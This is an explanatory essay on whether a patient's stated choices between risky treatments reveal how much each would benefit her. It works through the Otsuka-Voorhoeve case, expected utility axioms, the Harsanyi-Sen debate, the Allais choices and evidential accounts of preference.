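# Do people's stated choices between treatments show what would benefit them, and when should others act on them?

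## From a choice between two treatments to a judgement about benefit

A stated preference is what a person says she would choose, as distinct from what she actually chooses. Doctors ask patients for their preferences before recommending a treatment, and health economists survey the public's preferences to compare the value of drugs and operations. In both settings, when someone says she would take one treatment over another, people tend to conclude that she can expect more benefit from it and that anyone choosing for her should choose it too. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether either conclusion follows. Much of the argument concerns risky options, because a choice between gambles seems to show how large the benefits are as well as which is larger.

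### The case

The philosophers Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, imagined a young adult in perfect health who learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments. The two are equally likely, and no test can tell her which it will be. As Algander and Reisner (2016) describe the case in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases*, the slight impairment would make it difficult for her to walk more than two kilometres, and the very severe one would leave her bedridden unless other people helped her to sit up and move about in a wheelchair.

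She must choose one of two treatments before she knows which impairment is coming. Treatment A works only against the very severe impairment, which it would reduce to a severe one. She could then sit up on her own all day but would still need help to move about. Treatment B works only against the slight impairment, which it would cure.

| | If the very severe impairment was coming (probability ½) | If the slight impairment was coming (probability ½) |
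|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | Severe impairment | Slight impairment |
| Treatment B | Very severe impairment | Full health |

Treatment A would narrow the gap between her two possible futures, while Treatment B would widen it, since it could leave her either perfectly well or bedridden. She says she is indifferent between the treatments.

### What her indifference implies

To turn her answer into a claim about benefit, we need numbers for the outcomes as well as the chances. Let u(severe) be a number for how well her life would go for her with the severe impairment, and likewise for the other three conditions. How well a person's life goes for her is her well-being, and philosophers sometimes use "utility" to mean a number for it. The expected utility of a treatment is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence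 of the Priority View*, does the same calculation with lives. An act with a one in two chance of saving eight people has an expected total of four lives saved, while an act with a one in three chance of saving nine has an expected total of three, so the first act is the better bet even though it would save fewer people if it succeeded.

Suppose that the patient's indifference means that the two treatments have the same expected utility for her. Then

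½u(severe) + ½u(slight) = ½u(very severe) + ½u(full health).

Doubling both sides and moving two of the terms across gives

u(severe) − u(very severe) = u(full health) − u(slight).

The left side is the improvement from treatment A, if she turns out to need it, and the right side is the improvement from treatment B. So going from bedridden to sitting up unaided is exactly as large a benefit as going from a two-kilometre limit to no limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from her indifference between the treatments.

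For illustration, suppose full health has a utility of 1, the slight impairment 0.9, the severe 0.4 and the very severe 0.3. Treatment A then has an expected utility of 0.65 (half of 0.4 plus half of 0.9), and so does treatment B (half of 0.3 plus half of 1). Going from very severe to severe impairment adds 0.1, as does going from slight impairment to full health. If the slight impairment were a little worse for her, at 0.88, treatment A would fall to 0.64 and, by this calculation, she ought to prefer B.

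The equal chances matter. If the very severe impairment had a probability of only one quarter and she were still indifferent, treatment A would help her in one case out of four and treatment B in three out of four. The improvement from A would have to be three times as large to make up for that. In general, where p is the probability of the very severe impairment, indifference implies

[u(severe) − u(very severe)] ÷ [u(full health) − u(slight)] = (1 − p) ÷ p.

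A researcher who varied p until the patient was indifferent would therefore learn the ratio between the two improvements, but not how good or bad any of the four conditions is in absolute terms. Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves such ratios unchanged. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

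### Two meanings of "utility", and the QALY

Economists also use "utility" for a number that represents a person's preferences, so that one option has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. That definition doesn't mention her good. Broome thinks that using the word both for this and for well-being has led to mistakes, first in economics and more recently in philosophy, where his example is Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument. He wants philosophers to stop using "utility" to mean well-being.

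The two-treatment equation shows why he minds. If u represents the patient's preferences between gambles, and those preferences are consistent enough for expected utility theory to apply, the equation restates her indifference in symbols and is true more or less by definition. But if u is her well-being, the equation is a claim about how her life would go, and it could be false.

Health economists use their own scale, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. If the invented figures above are weights of this kind, and the patient has forty years to live whatever happens, each treatment would give her 0.1 × 40 = 4 QALYs if she turned out to need that treatment. Each has an even chance of helping, so each offers two expected QALYs.

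The weights often come from stated preferences between gambles. In the standard gamble, an interviewer describes two options: living in a given health state for certain, or a gamble between full health and death. The person says what chance of full health would make the two options equally good. Someone who answers 90 per cent gives that state a weight of 0.9. The two-treatment case is similar, except that death is not a possible outcome.

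A QALY measures health over time, which is narrower than well-being. In *Why Health-Related Inequalities Matter and which Ones Do*, Voorhoeve counts health both as a part of well-being and as a means to other parts of it, such as income and education. A postman and a translator with the same mobility problem might be given the same QALY weight, but the problem may reduce their well-being by very different amounts.

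### Three steps from her answer to a stranger's decision

Now suppose that somebody else has to provide the treatment: a stranger who wants to do the right thing by her and is considering her fate alone. As Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, reports, Otsuka and Voorhoeve thought it reasonable for this stranger to "share her indifference" and supply either one. Getting from her answer to that verdict takes three steps:

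1. from what she says to what she would prefer if she were fully informed, thinking clearly and attending only to her own interests;
2. from that preference to her expected benefit, meaning the gain in well-being in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together;
3. from her expected benefit to what the stranger should do.

A real patient's answer can differ from her informed, self-interested preference for several reasons. She may never have met anyone who is bedridden and may picture the life wrongly. She may lean towards treatment A because she dreads what nursing her would do to her sister, which is a decent reason but not one about her own good. Or she may hear that the chance is one half and think "probably not me". Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, therefore sets two conditions on the preferences used to measure well-being. They must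 concern the person's own interests, and they must be the ones she would have after thinking carefully about the relevant facts. In the original case, he and Voorhoeve had assumed that the patient's actual preferences met these conditions. The assumption is fair in a thought experiment, but it means that nobody can learn from the case how often the answers of actual patients or survey respondents would meet them.

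The step from an informed preference to an expected benefit is harder than it looks, partly because a definition can hide it. In a later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve define expected utility in a way that makes the step automatic. One prospect has higher expected utility for a person than another if and only if someone deliberating calmly and rationally, with all the pertinent information and only her interests in view, would prefer it for her sake. If such deliberation would end in indifference, the expected utilities are equal. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also require these preferences to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which are consistency conditions on choices between gambles.

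Numbers obtained in this way may not give the sizes of benefits, because even an informed and entirely self-interested patient might be cautious. Perhaps curing the slight impairment would do her more good than easing the very severe one, and she is indifferent between the treatments only because treatment A protects her against the worst that could happen. The equation would then understate the benefit of treatment B.

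Even with the right figure for her expected benefit, the stranger must still decide whether it is morally permissible to act on it. Algander and Reisner identify a claim that would answer this question, which they call the moral premise: when a choice affects only one person, a third party may do whatever maximises that person's expected utility. They argue that survey answers cannot establish this premise, because people who say which treatment they would want for themselves are judging what would be good for them and may not be making a moral judgement.

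The point matters because Otsuka and Voorhoeve devised the case as an argument against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more, morally, the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Prioritarians usually deny the moral premise. They can accept that the two treatments are worth the same to the patient and still say the stranger should supply treatment A, because it would help her in the worse condition. In health policy, *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes* (Nord, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 1999) similarly separates the utility of care to an individual from its value to society. Nord and colleagues want the severity of an illness to count separately in the value to society. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite this research for people's views of such cases.

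A doctor can also act on a patient's answer without judging what would benefit her. If she asks for treatment B, the doctor may give it to her because the decision is hers to make. Otsuka accepts that people often have such reasons of autonomy, and that these can hold even when someone's actual preference differs from what it would be rational for her to want. But they are reasons to respect her choice, and they would apply equally if it did her no good. The verdict on the two treatments does not rest on them, and Porter notes that its authors say so explicitly. As a further precaution against relying on them, Otsuka later imagined a chooser who does not know what the affected person actually prefers and has no time to ask.

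### Whether preferences make things good or only indicate what is good

People who infer benefit from preference may hold either of two views. On the first, well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences, so sitting up unaided is good for the patient because she wants it, or would want it if she knew more. On the second, preferences only indicate well-being. Sitting up is good for her because of what she can then do and enjoy, and a well-informed preference will reflect how good it is. Otsuka holds the second view. He thinks that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but he uses ideal preferences to measure how good those things are. Algander and Reisner likewise observe that the argument about the two treatments does not depend on the first view, as long as people's answers accurately reflect how well their lives would go.

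An objection to the preference theory therefore does not by itself refute the inference from choice to benefit, nor does accepting the theory justify it. If well-being were nothing but satisfied preference, the patient would be better off with whichever outcome she prefers. A defender of the inference would still have to explain why her choices between gambles show how much better off she is, rather than how much she dislikes gambling.

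### Four views

Four views differ over what a patient's choice between treatments shows about what would benefit her and what others should do. The first is that a rational preference measures benefit. Otsuka argues that the sizes of the benefits can be inferred from a preference that is informed, self-interested and consistent. The second is that preferences are fallible evidence of benefit, so what people say they would choose is a useful guide only to the extent that they understand the options and have their own good in mind. The third is that attitudes to risk are separate from benefit, so even an ideal patient's choice may combine how much she stands to gain with how much she minds uncertainty. Broome raises this possibility against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. The fourth, which Parfit and Porter defend, is that expected benefit does not settle what to do for another person. On this view,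 a stranger could know exactly what each treatment was worth to the patient and still be obliged to give her the one with the slightly lower expected benefit.

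## The view that a rational preference measures benefit

Otsuka holds that a patient's preferences between gambles can show how large her benefits would be, as long as those preferences meet certain standards. A ranking of the outcomes alone could not show this. Suppose the patient in the two-treatment case ranks full health first, then the slight impairment, then the severe one, then the very severe one. Her ranking does not show whether going from the slight impairment to full health would benefit her more or less than going from the very severe impairment to the severe one. Her preferences between gambles can show this, because to choose between gambles she has to weigh one improvement against the other.

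### Building a scale by matching gambles

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

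The standard gamble works in the same way. For the patient, put the very severe impairment at 0, in place of death, and full health at 1. Suppose she finds the slight impairment exactly as good as a gamble with a 6/7 chance of full health, or about 86 per cent. The slight impairment then has a utility of 6/7. If she matches the severe impairment with a gamble that offers only a 1/7 chance of full health, it has a utility of 1/7. (These invented answers express the same preferences as the earlier figures of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1, with a different zero and unit.)

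The scale now predicts how she would compare treatments A and B, which nobody has asked her to do. Both have an expected utility of 1/2 (half of 1/7 plus half of 6/7 for A, half of 0 plus half of 1 for B), so she should be indifferent between them. If she firmly preferred A, no single scale would fit all her answers.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out four conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences must meet for one scale to represent them all: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

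Completeness requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If one drug would protect her sight and another her hearing, she can prefer either or find them equally good, but she violates completeness if she finds them impossible to compare. Few people think rationality requires completeness, as Otsuka concedes.

Transitivity requires that if she finds surgery at least as good as radiotherapy, and radiotherapy at least as good as tablets, she also finds surgery at least as good as tablets. The usual defence is that someone who breaks this rule could lose money for nothing. She would swap tablets for radiotherapy, then radiotherapy for surgery, and then pay a fee to get the tablets back.

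Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. If she ranks full health above the slight impairment and the slight impairment above death, she must find some gamble between full health and death exactly as good as the slight impairment. Many people say they would never risk death for a small gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

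Under independence, she should ignore whatever two options have in common. Suppose she prefers physiotherapy to tablets, then learns of a one in ten chance that the clinic will close and she will get neither. She should still ask for physiotherapy, since a closure would leave her in the same position whatever she had asked for. It follows that each extra percentage point of probability counts equally, so raising her chance of a cure from 0 to 1 per cent should matter to her as much as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent, or from 99 per cent to certainty. Many people do not react to risk this way, which is why independence has attracted more criticism than the other axioms in debates about risk.

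### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions for the same person differ only in where they set zero and in the size of their unit. She doesn't have to calculate anything or to have heard of expected utility. Someone who accepts the axioms is committed to ranking gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, even though none of the axioms mentions this rule.

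The result covers only gambles with known probabilities, though, so it applies better when a doctor can tell the patient the odds than when she has to guess them. It also gives no way to compare people. Two patients could answer every question about gambles identically even if one found all four conditions bearable and the other found even the best of them bleak.

For the question of benefit, the most serious limit is that different scales can fit all the same choices. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed this out in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. We could square every number on the scale and describe the same behaviour by saying that the person maximises the expected square root of her utility. The patient's four utilities of 0, 1/7, 6/7 and 1 would become 0, 1/49, 36/49 and 1. On the original scale, easing the very severe impairment and curing the slight one are equal improvements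 of 1/7. On the squared scale, the first is worth 1/49 and the second 13/49, so the cure is thirteen times as large a benefit. The original scale is more convenient because it allows us to take a simple average, but Arrow saw no ethical significance in that.

Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that the components of such theorems can be interpreted in several ways. Anyone who reads the utilities as amounts of well-being needs an argument from outside the mathematics.

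### Otsuka's route from preference to good

Broome complained that Otsuka and Voorhoeve simply assumed that utility measures well-being. Otsuka tries to supply an argument for this assumption. He accepts that people's actual preferences often violate the axioms, and that satisfying all four would not make a preference informed or self-interested. So he begins with idealised preferences, which he takes to satisfy the axioms and to be informed and self-interested. He then borrows a premise from an earlier article by Broome himself, that a rational, self-interested person would prefer whichever of two alternatives is better for her. It follows that a function representing her idealised preferences also represents her good.

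The premise is hard to deny, but it mainly establishes the order of the options. If the ideal patient prefers treatment A, A is the better prospect for her. Arrow's squared scale would rank the conditions and treatments in the same order, as long as we averaged the square roots of its values. So Otsuka needs a further reason to think the original scale gives the sizes of the benefits.

Otsuka draws on the work of the philosopher James Griffin. Many different things make a life go well, such as being able to move about, having friends and being free of pain, and there is no common unit for counting them before we compare them. Griffin argues that measuring well-being has to start from a person's informed preferences between whole lives. He calls these preferences "quantitatively basic", meaning that they do not rest on an earlier judgement about amounts. Otsuka also cites Broome's remark that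 we have no use for quantities of good except when we weigh differences in good against one another. If Griffin and Broome are both right, there is no separate amount of benefit that the ideal patient could misjudge. Calling one improvement larger than another means, roughly, that it counts for more when she weighs them properly.

All this is compatible with Otsuka's view that preferences measure well-being but do not constitute it. The distinction would matter if the patient became depressed and stopped caring whether she could sit up. If her good consisted in satisfying her actual desires, sitting up might no longer benefit her. On Otsuka's account it can still benefit her, and how much depends on how she would weigh it if she were thinking clearly about her own interests.

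He extends the argument to cases where only one kind of thing matters, such as physical pain. We could count the firing nerve fibres, but twice as many might not produce twice as much suffering. Even two headaches that felt the same might not be equally bad for someone, since it could be rational for her to care more about relief when her life was going badly. Otsuka concludes that a quantity of pain differs from its effect on well-being, and that ideal preferences measure the effect.

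This is persuasive about nerve fibres, but it doesn't show that the preferences have to be between gambles. Health economists also use the time trade-off, in which people compare a shorter life in full health with a longer one in a worse condition. Someone who finds nine years in full health as good as ten with the slight impairment gives that impairment a weight of 0.9 without considering any gamble. Otsuka replies that the standard method makes the doubtful assumption that every extra year in a given condition is worth the same, and that researchers usually correct for this by asking about gambles over length of life. That is a fair criticism of the method in use, but it doesn't prove that every measure needs gambles.

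A sceptic can instead accept the axioms and say that the resulting numbers measure only the strength of a person's rational preferences. Otsuka argues that Parfit, at least, cannot say this, because Parfit explains the best life for someone as the one she has most self-interested reason to want. Against other sceptics, Otsuka relies on Griffin's argument, so his reply to them depends largely on whether there could be some other measure of benefit.

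### Harsanyi and his critics

Economists had already argued about this for decades. In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem about the value of risky prospects for a whole population. In Broome's version it has three premises. The first is that what is better for each individual satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The second is that what is better overall also satisfies them. The third is that a prospect is better overall if it is better for one person and at least as good for everyone else. Together these premises imply that overall value is a sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, the view that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total well-being.

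Harsanyi's theorem adds up people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had given no reason to think these utilities measure well-being. Sen granted that they are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but he saw "no obligation" to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us maximise a sum of people's utilities while refusing to call them a measure of welfare, and he considered this an elaborate form of camouflage.

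Harsanyi and Sen seem to have been talking past each other. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a quantity has no definite meaning unless there is a procedure for measuring it. Choices between gambles provide such a procedure. Sen thought he could understand amounts of welfare without one. In a dialogue he wrote to illustrate the dispute, the character who speaks for him says his welfare numbers come from introspection. Greaves finds both positions too extreme. Physicists cannot define "mass" by a measuring procedure that uses no other theoretical terms, yet the word has meaning. Equally, claiming to know by introspection that the prime minister's house might be "blorg" would not give that word a meaning.

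According to *Expected utility* (2002), Arrow described cardinal utility under certainty, a quantity that would give the sizes of differences between sure outcomes, as "a meaningless concept". That helps to explain why he attached no ethical weight to the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. But if no such quantity exists, critics can hardly object that the scale fails to match it.

Broome thinks that Harsanyi's own defence rested on a confusion about the word "utility", but that his theorem can support a better one. Suppose a patient prefers a middling outcome for certain to an even chance of a better or a worse one. We might infer that the possible loss is larger than the possible gain, since it counts for more in her choice. Her choice alone is weak evidence for this, because she may be better off avoiding risk as such. But under Harsanyi's theorem, the same utilities also determine how one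 person's gains weigh against another's losses. If amounts of well-being are whatever we weigh in such comparisons, the two roles together are much stronger evidence that utilities measure those amounts. This still isn't a proof, because a critic can reject one of the premises or offer another account of what an amount of well-being is.

### Two quantities, or one vague word?

In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes two things people may mean by an amount of well-being. One is a primitive quantity, independent of any theory of choice, and the other is the technical quantity that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method produces. She draws the distinction because prioritarians had increasingly stated their view in terms of the technical quantity, and she argues that the intuition in favour of the worse off does not support that version.

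Her slides for a 2016 talk, *Primitivist prioritarianism*, give the example of Olga, who faces the toss of a fair coin. Lottery A would give her a primitive well-being of either 0 or 81, while lottery B would give her 16 however the coin lands. Suppose that her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of her well-being, because risk to well-being is bad for her. Her utility is then 0 or 9 under lottery A and 4 under lottery B, so A is the better prospect for her by 4.5 to 4. In well-being, the best outcome is better than the middle one by 65, about four times the difference of 16 between the middle outcome and the worst. In utility, the two differences are 5 and 4. Someone who knew only how Olga would choose between gambles could work out the differences in utility but not the differences in well-being.

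Anyone who wants to use the first pair has to say what the numbers refer to, and Greaves has found few candidates. If well-being were simply happiness, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, provided there were finitely many. Or scientists might discover that happiness depends on some physical quantity, such as the concentration of a hormone, and we could use that. In either case, she sees no particular reason to expect the numbers to match how much a change matters to someone's life. A third idea is to score each dimension of a life, such as health, housing and education, and add up the scores. That works only if the value of each dimension is independent of the others, which is implausible, since being unable to walk far matters more to someone who lives up four flights of stairs.

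Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the word "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning for him to get wrong. She gives the example of asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. She tentatively concludes that talk of amounts of well-being was vague in a similar way before decision theory. Harsanyi should have said that he was making the word more precise, like a physicist announcing that "mass" will mean rest mass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a related comparison with temperature, which scientists could at first only rank as higher or lower and later learned to measure on a proper scale.

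If Greaves is right, the measure can be defended, but a health economist who reports that curing the slight impairment and easing the very severe one are equally large benefits is partly reporting a convention. The convention is reasonable because it reflects how much each improvement counts in an ideal chooser's decisions. But readers of her report may take "equally large" to mean that the patient would feel equally relieved or gain equally many abilities, and the convention doesn't support either reading.

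### The Allais choices

The argument so far depends on accepting the axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais challenged one of them, independence, with a pair of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these as choices between lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
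| First choice, option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose option 2 over option 1 because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for sure. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they take option 3 for the chance of the larger prize. The two choices differ only in the last column, where both options within each choice have the same prize. By independence, that column should make no difference.

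The effect on measurement is easy to see if we set the utility of $0 at 0. Preferring option 2 to option 1 implies

u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400),

and therefore 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). Preferring option 3 to option 4 implies exactly the opposite, 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400). Going by the first choice, the extra $100 is worth less than 1/33 of the gain from nothing to $2,400. Going by the second, it is worth more than 1/33. If a patient's choices between treatments followed the same pattern, the apparent size of a benefit would depend on whether one of her options happened to be safe.

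Allais put choices like these to the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory, who gave the inconsistent answers himself. Savage decided he had made a mistake and should correct his preferences. Otsuka agrees with him that rationality requires independence. Since Otsuka's claim concerns ideal preferences, he can accept that survey respondents often make the Allais choices. His claim would be weaker if someone could understand the options perfectly, see that her answers conflict with independence, and still reasonably keep them. Allais thought such a person could be rational, and the dispute remains open.

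Broome defends independence by arguing that the table may leave something out. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 might involve bitter regret, which would make it a worse outcome than winning nothing in the second choice. Once the table includes the regret, the two choices no longer differ only in the last column, and the preferences can satisfy independence after all. But redescribing outcomes in this way could excuse almost any inconsistency, so there must be limits on which differences count. Regret does seem a legitimate one for a patient, since it can make her life worse. But then "bedridden" no longer has a single utility. Being bedridden after turning down a certain slight impairment for a gamble may be worse than being bedridden through bad luck alone, and an interviewer who uses the first to work out the utility of the second will get the wrong figure.

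Otsuka's last line of defence is to give up independence and keep the rest. He points to rank-dependent expected utility theory, a generalisation that permits the Allais choices. In this theory the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the ranking from worst to best as well as on its probability. The sizes of the utilities still come from preferences between risky prospects, and this is the feature that his argument needs. (Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which a later section discusses, also accommodates the Allais choices.)

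The generalisation does change what the two-treatment case can tell us. Suppose that the patient gives the worse half of an even gamble a weight of 0.6 and the better half 0.4. Her indifference between the treatments then implies

0.6[u(severe) − u(very severe)] = 0.4[u(full health) − u(slight)].

Curing the slight impairment is now one and a half times as large a benefit as easing the very severe one, although her answer is the same as before. Otsuka can still say that her ideal preferences determine how much each treatment would benefit her. But nobody could work this out from her indifference alone. They would also need to ask enough other questions to find out her weights, and decide which theory of rational choice to apply.

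He treats completeness, transitivity and continuity differently. Prioritarians usually represent well-being by precise numbers. He argues that if they are entitled to do so, they have no grounds for denying that ideal preferences about well-being are complete, transitive and continuous. This argument is effective against prioritarians, but it does not answer a doctor who suspects that the good of sight and the good of hearing cannot be compared so exactly, because the doctor never assumed that they could be.

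### From ideal preferences to actual answers

Even if every objection so far fails, Otsuka's argument is about an ideally rational person, who doesn't exist. An actual patient's answer has the same authority only if it matches the answer she would give if she were ideally rational. Researchers can partly check this by asking her about several gambles and seeing whether one scale fits her answers. One scale did fit when she matched the slight impairment at 6/7 and the severe one at 1/7 and was then indifferent between the treatments. If her answers contradicted each other, at least one would have to change, but researchers couldn't tell which from the contradiction alone.

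Consistency is much weaker evidence of the other two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that expected utility theory does not require self-interest, so someone may prefer to die rather than let his child die. It also reports Sen's suggestion that describing a person's psychology takes three rankings: one for her narrow self-interest, one that includes her sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against her interests altogether. A patient who avoids every risk of becoming bedridden because she has promised to look after her brother could satisfy all four axioms. The scale that fits her answers would then partly measure how much her promise matters to her.

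Her answers could also be consistent but based on a factual mistake. If she imagines that bedridden people are never happy, she may apply that false belief to every gamble, and her answers will still agree with one another. Before a hospital treats her numbers as measures of how much she would benefit, it needs reason to think she would give the same answers after spending time with people who live in those conditions.

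## The view that preferences are fallible evidence of benefit

Otsuka's measure relies on the preferences of an ideally rational patient. Another approach is to start with an actual patient's answer and ask how far to trust it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) recommend this approach to welfare economists, who usually judge whether a policy makes people better or worse off by whether people get what they prefer.

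Hausman and McPherson reject the theory that seems to lie behind this practice, that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. People's preferences can be unselfish or mistaken, and the theory would still fail if the mistakes were corrected. They deny that preferring one thing to another could by itself make it better for someone, "no matter what conditions one imposes" on the preference (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). But they argue that welfare economics does not need the theory. It only needs preferences to be good evidence of what benefits people, which they are when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.

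Otsuka's conditions are much harder to meet, although they look similar. A reasonably good judge can be muddled about lotteries. She might make the Allais choices and still know well whether losing her long walks would matter much to her.

Hausman later split the second condition into two, true beliefs about one's options and competence in evaluating them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, illustrates the resulting three assumptions with a woman who chooses to drink something that contains arsenic. She may not know about the arsenic. She may know, but feel so low that she wrongly thinks death would be good for her. Or she may know that it would be bad for her and drink anyway, because only her death will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. She makes the same choice in all three cases,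 and it is never evidence that the drink is good for her.

### How much an answer should change a doctor's mind

If preferences are evidence, we can ask how strong the evidence is. Suppose a doctor is choosing between treatments A and B for the patient in the two-treatment case. Based on other patients, he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B offers her the greater expected benefit. She knows things he doesn't, such as how much of her life she spends on long walks, so he asks which treatment she prefers, and she says B.

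How far he should move depends on how often patients say B when B is better for them and how often they say it when A is. Suppose the figures are 80 per cent and 20 per cent. Out of a hundred such patients, B would be better for 40, of whom 32 would say so. A would be better for the other 60, of whom 12 would mistakenly say B. So 44 patients would say B, and 32 of them would be right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

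(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

Her answer has raised the chance that B is better from 40 to 73 per cent, so the doctor now has good reason to change his mind. But suppose his wording pushes patients towards B, so that 60 per cent of those who would be better off with A still say B.

| | Say B, and B is better | Say B, but A is better | Chance that B is better, given that she says B |
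|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 73% |
| Question that pushes towards B | 32 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 47% |

In the second case her answer barely changes his initial estimate of 40 per cent, and A is still more likely to be the better treatment. She might be equally sincere and confident in both cases.

A push of this kind would probably also affect the patients for whom B is better. If 95 per cent of them said B, a patient who said B would still have only a 51 per cent chance of being right. An answer of A would be very good evidence, since only 2 of the 26 patients who gave it would be wrong. The same reasoning applies when the first condition fails. If many patients choose treatment A to spare their families the work of nursing them, an answer of A is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, and an answer of B is stronger. A doctor who knows the direction of the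 bias can therefore still learn from patients' answers.

The calculation covers only which treatment is better, but the doctor also needs to know by how much. Suppose that B would be better by 0.06 on some scale of well-being for the patients it suits, and worse by 0.02 for the others. Then even a 47 per cent chance that B suits her is enough to justify it, because 0.47 × 0.06 is more than 0.53 × 0.02. The doctor cannot learn those sizes from her one-word answer. To get evidence about them, he would have to ask her about gambles, as Otsuka proposes, and her answers would be fallible too.

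### Checking the conditions without a theory of well-being

The figures of 80 and 20 per cent were invented. To find the real ones, a researcher would have to identify the patients for whom B really was better and count how many of them had said so. That requires a way to tell what was better for them without asking what they preferred. This is a serious problem for Hausman and McPherson, who want economists to use preferences without first settling what well-being is. In a critical note on their article, Sarch argues that they have not yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough as evidence, or to be the best evidence we have. Defining a "good judge" as someone whose preferences match her good would not help, because the claim that good judges' preferences are reliable would then be true by definition, and nobody could use it to pick out the good judges.

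Hausman answers that economists can rely on platitudes that people of every philosophical persuasion accept, such as that enjoyment makes a life go better and illness makes it go worse. If patients regularly turned down a safe and painless cure, we would suspect, even without a theory of well-being, that their preferences were poor evidence of what would benefit them.

Hersch asks why we should bother to find out what people choose if platitudes can tell us what is good for them. He suggests a charitable reading, on which we use platitudes to test people's preferences in easy cases. If their choices agree with the platitudes, we can infer that they are good judges and trust their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers.

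Such a test may not establish much about the two treatments. Almost anyone would pass it by agreeing that it is better to sit up than to be stuck in bed, and better to walk as far as one likes than to stop after two kilometres. The doctor wants to learn from the patient which improvement is larger, and platitudes like these don't settle that question. A patient could get every easy comparison right and still have only a vague idea of the answer.

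Hersch is willing to grant the extrapolation, but his main objection is that other measures pass the same test. People seem to be competent judges of how well their lives are going most of the time, so surveys of life satisfaction also count as evidence. Survey answers can be unreliable. In one experiment, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly raised people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole. But Hausman accepts preferences as evidence even though they are occasionally mistaken, so he can hardly reject surveys for the same fault. When two measures both pass the test but disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to believe one over the other.

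Hersch's medical example is a 1996 study of colonoscopy by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, in which patients rated their pain during the procedure and judged the whole experience afterwards. The later judgements had almost no correlation with how long the procedure had lasted (0.03), but correlated much better (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain over the last three minutes. A patient may therefore remember a long procedure that ended with mild pain as less bad than a short one that ended with severe pain, even if the long one involved more pain overall. Hersch adds an experiment with unpleasant sounds in which most people chose the longer noise for this reason. We need at least part of a theory of well-being to say whether these people chose what was worse for them. They did if well-being is the sum of how we feel from moment to moment, but they may not have if it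 also matters how we remember our lives.

One reply is that the measures usually agree. Hersch accepts this but points out that they can diverge on large questions, such as whether economic growth makes a country's people better off. (Growth has been found to do little for their happiness, though some economists dispute this.) Using preferences may also be more convenient, or show more respect for people's autonomy, but neither makes them a better measure of well-being. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, argues only for "cautious use of preferences as indicators of well-being".

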